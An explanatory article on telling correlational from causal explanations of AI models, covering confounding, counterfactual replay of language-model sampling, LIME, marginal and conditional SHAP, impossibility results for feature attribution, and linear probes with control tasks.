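# Telling correlation from cause in explanations of AI models

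## What separates a correlational explanation from a causal one?

A correlational explanation of an AI model's output names something that occurs together with the output or predicts it, while a causal explanation names something whose change would change the output. This distinction, long established in statistics and the philosophy of science, matters for AI because most current models are neural networks, which consist of many layers of numerical operations. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern these operations, so researchers have to infer the network's rules from evidence. Evidence that two things occur together is much easier to collect than evidence that one causes the other.

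To study why a chatbot refused a request, a researcher records the model's activations, the numbers the network computes at one of its internal points while processing an input, for that request and a few thousand others. A certain pattern in those numbers appears when the model refuses and seldom otherwise. A correlational explanation of the refusal is that refusals go with this pattern, while a causal one is that the model would have answered without it. A report could easily confuse the two, but the recordings support only the correlational explanation. The pattern might produce refusals, or it might be a by-product of whatever does.

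Correlation is also symmetric, unlike explanation. If refusals correlate with the pattern, then the pattern correlates with refusals. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) applies the philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation to the outputs of algorithms. On that account, an explanation answers a question about what would have been different under other conditions.

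### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about correlation and cause into three levels. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) calls them seeing, doing and imagining. Here, *h* is the state of the network at some internal point and *y* is the output.

- **Association** concerns p(y | h), the probability of the output given that one observes the state h. If it differs from p(y), the probability of that output overall, then h carries information about y.
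- **Intervention** concerns p(y | do(h)). The "do" means that the researcher sets h to a chosen value, whatever the network would have computed there, and lets the rest of the computation run.
- **Counterfactual** questions concern one case that has already happened. Given this input, this internal state and this output, what would the output have been if the state had been different?

Evidence from one level does not in general answer a question at a higher level, and collecting more evidence of the same kind does not help.

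Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Position* to show what a researcher can claim at each level. At the level of association, the researcher labels prompts by whether the model refused or complied, then trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from a layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, refusal can be decoded from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model uses the information there.

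At the level of intervention, the researcher overwrites the activations at that layer and compares refusal rates with and without the change. If the rates differ, intervening there affects refusals under the conditions tested. This does not show that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, since other routes through the network may also produce refusals, or that the effect will hold under a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the model's training to refuse).

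The counterfactual question is what change in the activations would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak prompt that worked. Averages across prompts cannot answer this. Suppose an intervention raises the refusal rate from 40% to 60%. It may have switched 20% of all prompts from compliance to refusal and left the rest unchanged, or it may have switched 30% to refusal and 10% to compliance. The average is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the model would have refused that particular prompt. An answer for that one prompt doesn't support conclusions about other prompts unless the researcher also has a model of how the parts of the system depend on one another.

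Much of the confusion comes from questions that don't specify what to measure. Statisticians call the exact quantity that would answer a question its *estimand*. "Does this layer matter for refusal?" could have several estimands. One is how well a probe can read refusal from the layer. Another is the average treatment effect, E[y | do(h = 1)] − E[y | do(h = 0)], which is the average change in the output y when the researcher switches a pattern h in the layer from off to on. Joshi and colleagues argue that every claim about a model's internals should come with its estimand, the interventions it covers, and the rival explanations that the evidence cannot rule out.

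Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often papers word their claims more strongly than their evidence supports. With the language model Claude Opus 4.5 as the main annotator, they compared the causal level of the wording with that of the method for 186 claims in 50 papers. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported. That figure depends heavily on how one reads a few common words. The coding scheme treats "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual claims, but many researchers mean something weaker by them. If the 12 claims that were flagged only for conventional phrasing are not counted as overstated, the share falls to 47%. Seven language models that classified the same claims agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was. Joshi and colleagues present the result as a finding about loose vocabulary,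 not unreliable experiments, and it seems to support no more than that.

### Confounding

p(y | h) and p(y | do(h)) usually differ because of a confounder, a third factor that influences both h and y and so makes them correlate even if neither causes the other. Suppose that half of 1,000 prompts mention a weapon, and that an early layer of the network detects the mention. This detection makes both the pattern and refusal more likely, by separate routes, but the pattern itself has no effect on refusal.

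| Prompts | Number | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon mentioned, pattern present | 450 | 360 |
| Weapon mentioned, pattern absent | 50 | 40 |
| No weapon, pattern present | 50 | 5 |
| No weapon, pattern absent | 450 | 45 |

The model refuses 365 of 500 prompts (73%) when the pattern is present and 85 of 500 (17%) when it is absent. A probe would do well on this data, and a chart of it would look convincing. But if a researcher forces the pattern on for every prompt, the model still refuses 80% of the weapon prompts and 10% of the others, or 45% overall. Forcing the pattern off also gives 45%, so the average treatment effect is zero.

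A researcher who had recorded which prompts mention a weapon could have found this without intervening, because within each half of the prompts the refusal rate is the same with and without the pattern. The general method, called backdoor adjustment, is to compute p(y | h, z) separately for each value z of the confounder and then average the results, weighting each by how common that value is. The method is reliable only if the list of confounders is complete, which is hard to achieve for a neural network. Joshi and colleagues point out that a probe's success is equally compatible with some other concept in an earlier layer driving both the activations and the refusal. Nobody may have thought to label that concept.

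### Why a model is easier to experiment on than a patient

Causal claims are much easier to test on a trained model than in medicine or economics. The model's settings stay fixed, copies are identical, and a researcher can feed in the same input twice with one thing changed. A doctor cannot give one patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment, so medical researchers randomise over many patients, which yields only averages. Economists often cannot randomise, and a central bank cannot run last year again with a different interest rate.

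*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A map of its internal features suggested that a "Texas" feature became active on the way to the answer, Austin. To test this hypothesis, the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and put one for California in its place, and the model answered Sacramento. If the hypothesis had been wrong, the swap could have shown it. Šekrst and Geld caution that the features came from a second network trained to imitate the original, so the test is not wholly independent of that substitute, and that each prompt took a great deal of human effort.

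Rerunning a language model has one complication of its own. The model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore differ by luck alone. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, deal with this by separating the luck from the computation. They write the choice of the next token as

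next token = argmax over w of [score(w) + U(w)],

where U(w) is a random number drawn afresh for each candidate token w from a bell-like, lopsided distribution named after the statistician Emil Gumbel. This procedure gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling, but all the chance now sits in the U values. Once those are fixed, the text is fully determined. A researcher can store the values, or infer plausible ones from a text that already exists, then change one thing in the model and replay the run with the same luck. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the same device with a changed input in place of a changed model.

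The replay depends on a convention for how the token is drawn. Other ways of drawing it would give the same probabilities in every experiment but different results for what one particular text would have been. Ravfogel and colleagues justify the Gumbel version by its simplicity and its long use in models of human choice. Using it, they found that edits meant to be narrow often had wider effects. For example, interventions aimed at gender also altered unrelated completions.

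Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable at present. Activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another, changes the variable of interest but does not specify which background factors to hold fixed. Their view looks too pessimistic for the narrow question of what the model would output if specific activations were replaced. If the network's settings, the input and the random draws are all recorded, a rerun with the replacement does give that output, subject to the convention about sampling. Their caution is more justified for claims about what the model would output without the concept of refusal, because the replaced activations may carry other things too.

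### Causes in the model and causes in the world

The word "cause" is also ambiguous because it can refer to what causes a model's output or to what causes the condition the model predicts. Fokoué describes how a model that reads chest X-rays can reach high accuracy by relying on hospital watermarks that happen to correlate with disease in its training data. Erasing the watermark may change the model's diagnosis without changing the patient's lungs, so the watermark is a cause of the output but only a correlate of the illness. Image resolution can work the same way if a hospital took its sharpest pictures of the patients at highest risk, because training then turns a correlation in the data into a real dependence in the model.

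Intervening on a feature can have two different effects to estimate, the change in the model's prediction and the change in the outcome itself. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) measures the second as the average difference in the outcome between setting a feature to a high value and setting it to a low one, and compares this with scores for how much the feature improves a predictor. Either measure can be high while the other is low. A fever caused by a disease helps to predict the disease, but bringing the fever down does not cure it. An exposure may cause illness entirely through some intermediate change in the body. If the predictor's inputs already include that change, adding the exposure improves its predictions little, so the exposure scores low even though removing it would prevent the illness.

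The outcome is also much harder to study, because nobody can rerun it. Flaxman and colleagues trained a network to estimate these effects from tables of data alone and tested it on simulated systems with known effects. Its estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.95 for simple linear systems, but at 0.74 for a comparable family with a hidden confounder. An auditor checking whether a hospital's model relies on watermarks can avoid hidden confounding by editing the image and running the model again. A doctor choosing a treatment has no way to rerun the patient's outcome, and the auditor's finding about the model is not medical advice.

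### Faithful and plausible explanations

People who receive an explanation seldom see the experiment behind it, if there was one, so they can usually judge only whether it sounds right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this quality plausibility and distinguish it from faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects the process that led to the prediction. Their example is a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached the forecast. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

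Whether an explanation is faithful depends on what caused the output. The statement "Refusals go with this pattern" can be true as a claim about co-occurrence, but it misleads readers who take it as an explanation of why the model refused.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against testing faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations, or by checking whether explanations help people do their jobs. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and their performance would improve, though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model decides. Raters cannot detect this by reading the explanations, because someone who already understood the model would not need them. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out and will fail on some inputs, so Jacovi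 and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than demanding perfect faithfulness. Six years later, the measurement problem is still open. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

The philosopher Donald Davidson drew a similar distinction for human action in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). A loan officer who turns down an applicant may know that the applicant's income is too low and may also dislike the applicant. Either reason would make sense of the refusal, but the officer may have acted on only one of them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson held that only a causal account of reasons can explain this difference. On this account, the reason the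 officer acted on is the one that caused the refusal. Philosophers still dispute the account, and Hieronymi (2011) offers a different one in *Reasons for Action*. But the low income, even if it is a good reason to refuse, seems a poor explanation if the officer would have turned down the same applicant on twice the salary.

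## What do feature-importance scores and surrogate models show?

Feature-importance scores and surrogate models are among the most common ways to explain models that work from a list of inputs, such as a credit model that reads income, debts and age. A feature attribution method gives each input feature a score for its share in one prediction. A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate the outputs of a complex one, so that people can read it instead. Some of these methods alter the model's inputs, and some only summarise patterns in data. Readers can seldom tell which from the labels on the results, even for the two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP.

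### How LIME fits a local surrogate

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a small linear surrogate around a single prediction. LIME has to run the model but doesn't need access to its internals. For a document classifier, the procedure is as follows.

1. List the words in the document.
2. Make many altered versions, each with a random set of words deleted.
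3. Run the model on every version and record its output.
4. Give each version a weight according to its similarity to the original, so that lightly altered versions count most.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from which words remain, using only a handful of words. The coefficients of those words are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

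Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]²,

where f is the original model, z is an altered document, z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words it keeps, and π(z) is the similarity weight. For images, patches of similar pixels take the place of words, and greying out a patch takes the place of deletion.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on new messages. The explanation for one message gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. That correlation could be found by counting words, without looking at the classifier. LIME added evidence that removing the word changed this classifier's output, which is a causal finding about the model.

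The finding is approximate because a straight line cannot represent every model. If "good" raises a review's score on its own and lowers it after "not", no single coefficient for "good" is right. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a model that labels sepia-toned images as retro. No set of patches explains that output, because the tone is in all of them. They suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits the altered samples, which would at least expose a poor fit.

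### How SHAP averages over coalitions

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which adapts a result from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its players when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. In SHAP the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction being explained and the model's average prediction.

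A coalition S is a set of features whose values are known, and v(S) is the prediction one would expect from knowing only those. The calculation reveals the features one at a time, notes how much v changes when feature *i* arrives, and averages that change over every possible order of arrival. Order matters because when two features carry the same information, the earlier one takes the credit. The resulting score is

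φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over all coalitions S that leave out *i*. The second bracket is what *i* adds to the coalition. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before *i*. Twenty features already give more than a million coalitions, so software usually approximates the sum. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP does this by running a regression like LIME's with different weights, which they chose so that the coefficients come out as Shapley values.

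Lundberg and Lee proved that only these scores satisfy three conditions. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. An absent feature scores zero. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as before, its score does not fall. This uniqueness gives SHAP much of its authority, but it holds only after someone has chosen v. A model that takes twenty numbers cannot run on twelve, so that choice includes deciding how to fill in the other eight.

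**Conditional SHAP** fills in the unknown features with values typical of inputs that share the known values, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. **Marginal SHAP** draws them from the whole dataset, regardless of the known values, so v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The two agree when the features are independent and generally differ when they are correlated.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional way, but to make the computation manageable they assumed that features are independent, which produces the marginal version. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that Kernel SHAP therefore estimates something other than what its definition describes. TreeSHAP, a fast version for models built from decision trees, has more than one way to compute the values, and its recent releases default to the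 marginal one, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). A chart labelled "SHAP values" could show either the conditional or the marginal quantity.

### Credit for a feature the model never reads

The difference is easiest to see with a model that doesn't use one of its inputs. Let f(x1, x2) = x1, so x2 has no effect. Both features follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and their correlation is 0.8. The input to explain is (1, 1), for which the model outputs 1. The average output is 0, so the two scores must add up to 1.

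| Known features | v, conditional | v, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the row for x2 differs. When x2 is 1, the expected value of x1 is 0.8 because of the correlation. Marginal SHAP does not use the correlation and draws x1 from its whole distribution, which has mean 0. With two features there are two possible orders, each with weight ½.

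- Conditional: φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6, and φ₂ = ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4.
- Marginal: φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1, and φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.

Conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature that the model never reads. In one example, the model outputs x1 and ignores x2, and the two features have a correlation of 0.8. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) derives a general formula for linear models with two correlated features. In this case, the formula sets x2's score to half the correlation times the value of x2. For the input (1, 1), x2 therefore scores 0.4, which is 40% of the output. For the input (1, −1), x2 would score −0.4 and x1 would score 1.4, although the output is still 1.

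The 0.4 is arithmetically correct and measures how much knowing x2 helps someone guess the output. It measures association, so a reader would be wrong to take it to mean that changing x2 would change the output.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues found the same pattern in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index a score of zero, while conditional SHAP gave it some of the credit and reduced the scores of the features the model did use.

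Conditional scores also depend on how many correlated features are listed. If x2 is an exact copy of x1, each gets half the credit. Adding another copy reduces each share to a third, even though the model and its outputs stay the same. Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore report different influence for a sensitive feature, depending on whether the auditors also listed a duplicate of it.

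### A perfect imitation that uses the wrong feature

Surrogates can fail in the same way. Suppose x2 always equals x1 in the data, and a researcher fits a surrogate to the recorded inputs and outputs of f. The surrogate g(x1, x2) = x2 matches f on every record, even though it uses only x2, which f ignores. More data of the same kind would not reveal this, but a single altered input with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 would, because the model outputs 1 and the surrogate outputs 0. LIME would also get this model right if it varied the two features separately, since the fitted line would have a slope of 1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

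A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the model's. It is easy to confuse with faithfulness, which, as Jacovi and Goldberg use the term, concerns the process that produced the output. The usual measure of fidelity is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. In the example, if the correlation between the features is 0.9 instead of 1, the best linear surrogate using only x2 still reaches an R² of 0.81.

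*Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) used random forests (averages of many decision trees) to imitate a neural network that grades essays. The forests used measurable features of the text and reached an R² of 0.81 to 0.95 on essays not used to fit them. The paper treats high fidelity as a precondition for interpreting the forest, which is sensible, since a surrogate that imitates the network badly can't explain it. But features of good writing tend to occur together, so a forest could rely on one of them while the network responds to another, and the R² would be much the same.

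A high-fidelity surrogate can also miss the part of a model that makes it useful. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates closely matched neural networks on several regression tasks but predicted the real outcomes less accurately than the networks did. In some cases the surrogates did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

### What makes a score causal

LIME and marginal SHAP run the model on altered inputs, so they are interventions. Conditional SHAP and surrogates fitted to recorded data use only combinations of features that occur naturally. Which effects a method can separate depends on which features it varies independently of the others. If a LIME user always changed x1 and x2 together, the regression could not separate their effects, and the explanation would be no better than the surrogate g.

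How a method averages its results also matters. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model's outputs are as follows:

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Switching x1 to 0 would change the output to 1.5, while switching x2 would not change it. Yet x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 0.25. The conditional and marginal versions both give these scores because the features are independent.

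The score for x1 is zero because SHAP averages two contributions that cancel. The model's average output is 0.75. If x1 is added first, the expected output rises by 0.25, to 1. If x2 is added first, the expected output rises to 1.25, and adding x1 then lowers it by 0.25. The score for x2 reflects its effect when x1 is unknown and might be 0, which is not the case here. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that SHAP's choice of v is flawed and propose one based on logic instead. A milder reading is that SHAP accounts for the difference between this prediction and the average one, while people often want to know what would change this prediction. SHAP can fail to show that even when its calculation consists entirely of interventions.

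Scores also describe one trained model, and a second training run may produce a model that relies on different features. If two features carry nearly the same information, the model may rely on either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proved that under these conditions no method can at once rank every feature, match each individual model, and stay the same when the model is retrained. The paper also reported unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In its lending example, income and the ratio of debt to income can each rank first about half the time, depending on the random seed used in training.

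Some researchers recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the order of features is unstable. This is useful for someone studying which features could support a good prediction. But an applicant rejected by a bank needs to know about the one model the bank used, and that model's own score may be accurate for this purpose even if it changes with retraining.

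### The dispute over correlated features

Researchers have argued for years about which version of SHAP is right. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) regarded the conditional values as the true ones. They warned that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model, and extended Kernel SHAP to handle correlated features. By that standard, the correct scores in the example are 0.6 and 0.4, and 1 and 0 are approximation errors.

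Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) took the opposite view in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish the real features of a person or object from the numbers entered into the model. The entered numbers cause the output, however the real features affect one another. Setting some of these numbers by hand leaves the others with their usual joint distribution, so marginal SHAP computes the expected output under the intervention, E[f | do(X_S = x_S)]. They therefore hold that Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define SHAP as they did, and that their approximation was right. Rozenfeld adds that conditional SHAP in effect treats correlated features as if each caused the other, then averages over the two directions.

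Janzing and colleagues' argument seems correct for the question they ask, which is how the model's output depends on its inputs. But defenders of conditional values have two objections, and one of them counts against marginal scores even on that question.

One objection to marginal SHAP is that it runs the model on inputs that could never occur. Rozenfeld, who favours marginal values, gives the example of a child under 16 with a driving licence. The model was not trained on such cases, so its outputs for them may be meaningless. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested the effect with artificial data in which they knew the right answer. Each record had 20 features that normally moved together, and in the outliers the first five broke the pattern. They trained a model that found the outliers with perfect accuracy, then checked whether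 those five features got the five highest scores. Marginal SHAP failed this check for about a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise, and for two thirds when it had the most. The conditional version failed far less often. Marginal SHAP had created new outliers by combining parts of different records, so its scores partly reflected artefacts of the method.

A model's developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Dylan Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so the scores make the models look fair. Rozenfeld calls unrealistic inputs a practical problem, whereas he sees conditional values as flawed in principle. He may be right, but the scores would still mislead an auditor about how a model like Slack's treats real applicants.

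The other objection is that marginal scores can miss indirect influence. A lender's model may discriminate by relying on an applicant's neighbourhood even if it doesn't use race directly. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal score for sex was zero, but the two models had similar conditional scores.

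Marginal SHAP's score of zero is accurate for the input labelled "sex", which the second model had learned to ignore. Frye and colleagues count the score against the method because the two models treat men and women in much the same way. The conditional score is a useful warning that predictions still correlate with sex, but it doesn't identify which other inputs carry the information, which an auditor would need to know to fix the model. Chen and colleagues remark that simpler tools, such as ordinary correlation analysis, can also find features that stand in for a sensitive one.

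Chen and colleagues propose choosing between marginal and conditional SHAP according to the purpose of the explanation, and two of their experiments support this. In one, they trained a model on loan records to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by score, then set them to their average values one after another in that order. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal SHAP ranking than with the conditional one, because conditional SHAP gave credit to features that the model used little or not at all.

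The other experiment used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model fitted to these data was of a type that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40. That ranking suits a shortlist, where the aim is to avoid missing a relevant gene and laboratory tests can eliminate the others. The conditional score is still correlational, and a laboratory test would be needed to establish a cause.

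### Causal Shapley values

A third version accounts for how the features affect each other in the world. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) define v(S) as the expected prediction after an intervention on the real features, whose effects spread to other features before the model uses them. A feature can thus receive credit directly, because the model uses it, or indirectly, because it changes another feature that the model uses.

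In the two-feature example, suppose x2 is the season, x1 is the temperature, and the model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone. Season affects temperature, so setting x2 to 1 raises the expected x1 to 0.8, and the scores are 0.6 for x1 and 0.4 for x2, as in conditional SHAP. If x1 causes x2 instead, or a third factor causes both, setting x2 doesn't change x1, and the scores are 1 and 0. The data can be identical in all three cases, but the 0.4 that conditional SHAP gives x2 reflects a real indirect effect only if x2 causes x1.

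Heskes and colleagues think marginal scores leave out something people want from an explanation. Marginal SHAP gives the same explanation of a bicycle-rental forecast for a winter day and an autumn day that are both 13 degrees, although 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn. Their method requires at least a partial causal diagram of the features, which neither the model nor the data can supply. Drawing one is easy for bicycle rentals but may not be for the hundreds of features in a lender's file.

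Martin and Haufe (2026) also argue in *cc-Shapley* that people need such causal knowledge to learn about the world from importance scores. They show that standard Shapley values can create spurious associations with as few as two features. When they corrected for the causal structure of the data, some associations disappeared and others reversed.

Even the meaning of a zero score depends entirely on the choice of value function v (*Null importance*, 2026). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, therefore recommend that anyone who reports such scores also report how the method filled in the missing features and what it compared the input with. This would settle many arguments about what a chart means.

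### The impossibility theorem

Even when v is chosen and reported, a score may reveal little about what would happen if a feature changed. In a study of cancer trials, Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021) took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives this as an example of an inference that does not hold in general.

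Their theorem applies to any method with two properties. *Completeness* means the scores add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over a set of reference inputs, the baseline. *Linearity* means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Marginal SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual one. Conditional SHAP breaks linearity when features are correlated, as the score of 0.4 for an unread feature shows, so the theorem does not cover that case.

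Suppose that a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the output responds to one feature near the current input, for example that it rises or that it falls. The user sees only the scores. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of accepting the second when that is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

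specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin achieves equality, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around its current value, and the baseline includes some values outside the small range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any given behaviour inside that range with simple bent lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but linear models do not, and the scores do identify a linear model's behaviour.

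A case with one feature shows why completeness causes the problem. Let the current value be 0 and the baseline be 1. Model A is f(x) = −x. Model B rises from 0 to 0.2 as x goes from 0 to 0.2, then falls to −1 at x = 1. Completeness fixes the score of both models at f(0) − f(1) = 1, yet a small increase in the feature lowers the output of A and raises that of B. The score depends only on the model's outputs at the current value and the baseline, so what the model does between them doesn't affect it. Linearity lets Bilodeau and colleagues extend the construction to many features by building a model out of separate functions and treating each one as a case with a single feature.

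The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the models people train avoid the problem. First, they prove that for a family of simple curves with one randomly drawn coefficient, and a suitable baseline, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the model's slope at least a quarter of the time. Second, they tested trained networks on eight standard datasets, five of them tables (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three of them collections of small images.

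For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples. To find the right answers, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and ran the network again. They then checked whether the scores could be used to tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and methods based on the model's slope at the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because they examine the model near that input. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

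These results seem damaging to the use of SHAP for advising rejected applicants, but less so to its other uses. In a loan experiment, Chen and colleagues found that marginal SHAP helped lower predicted risk. However, they used a simple additive model and moved each feature to its average, which is close to what the score measures.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model on inputs that answer it. To learn whether an output depends on a feature, a researcher can try random values of that feature within the relevant range and see whether the output moves. If the model's output cannot change faster than some known rate L, the range has width δ, and the smallest change worth detecting is ε, then n runs detect a real dependence with probability at least

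1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and never report one that is absent. With L = 1, a range of 5% and a threshold of 1%, five runs detect a dependence on one feature about 92% of the time.

The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels where a hospital watermark appears on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that searching through every combination of values takes roughly 20,000 runs to reach a detection rate above 90%. Erasing the watermark instead takes one run per image.

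## Do probes and feature labels show what a model uses?

A probe reads an attribute, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. A feature label is a short phrase, such as "days of the week", that describes what activates one internal part of the model. Researchers usually produce both by recording activations and looking for patterns, so both start out as correlational evidence. Like the refusal probe described earlier, they can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it.

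### What a linear probe measures

To train a probe for truth, a researcher collects a few thousand statements labelled true or false, runs the model on each, and records the activation h at one layer. The probe then computes

p(true | h) = σ(w · h + b),

where w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b and leaves the model alone. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new statements.

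An accurate probe can read a duplicate of the number that later layers use, just as a surrogate can rely on a duplicate of the input a model uses. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that changing the number the probe reads would then not affect the output. A probe may also pick up something that merely accompanies the attribute, such as word frequency, which correlates with part of speech (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

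Even when the model uses an attribute, the probe's weights can point in the wrong direction for changing it. Suppose one internal number equals the attribute plus noise, and another equals the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so the two numbers get equal and opposite weights even though the second carries no information about the attribute. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that the pattern that goes with a probe's output is Σw, where w is the probe's weights and Σ is the covariance of the activations. In this example, Σw involves only the first number, which is the one that carries the attribute.

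This matters for steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to an activation to shift the model's output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions where a change strongly affects later layers. Steering improved by a median of 118% for a Gemma model and 17% for a Llama model, while the probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

### Control tasks

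Early critics of probes also worried that a probe might learn the labels itself rather than read them from the model. If an activation identifies the current word, a large enough probe can learn almost any labelling of words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this with probes that predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model of the time. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorising them.

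"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real labels and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real labels and 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the larger probe learned random labels almost as well as real ones, its accuracy was weak evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to recover from the first layer.

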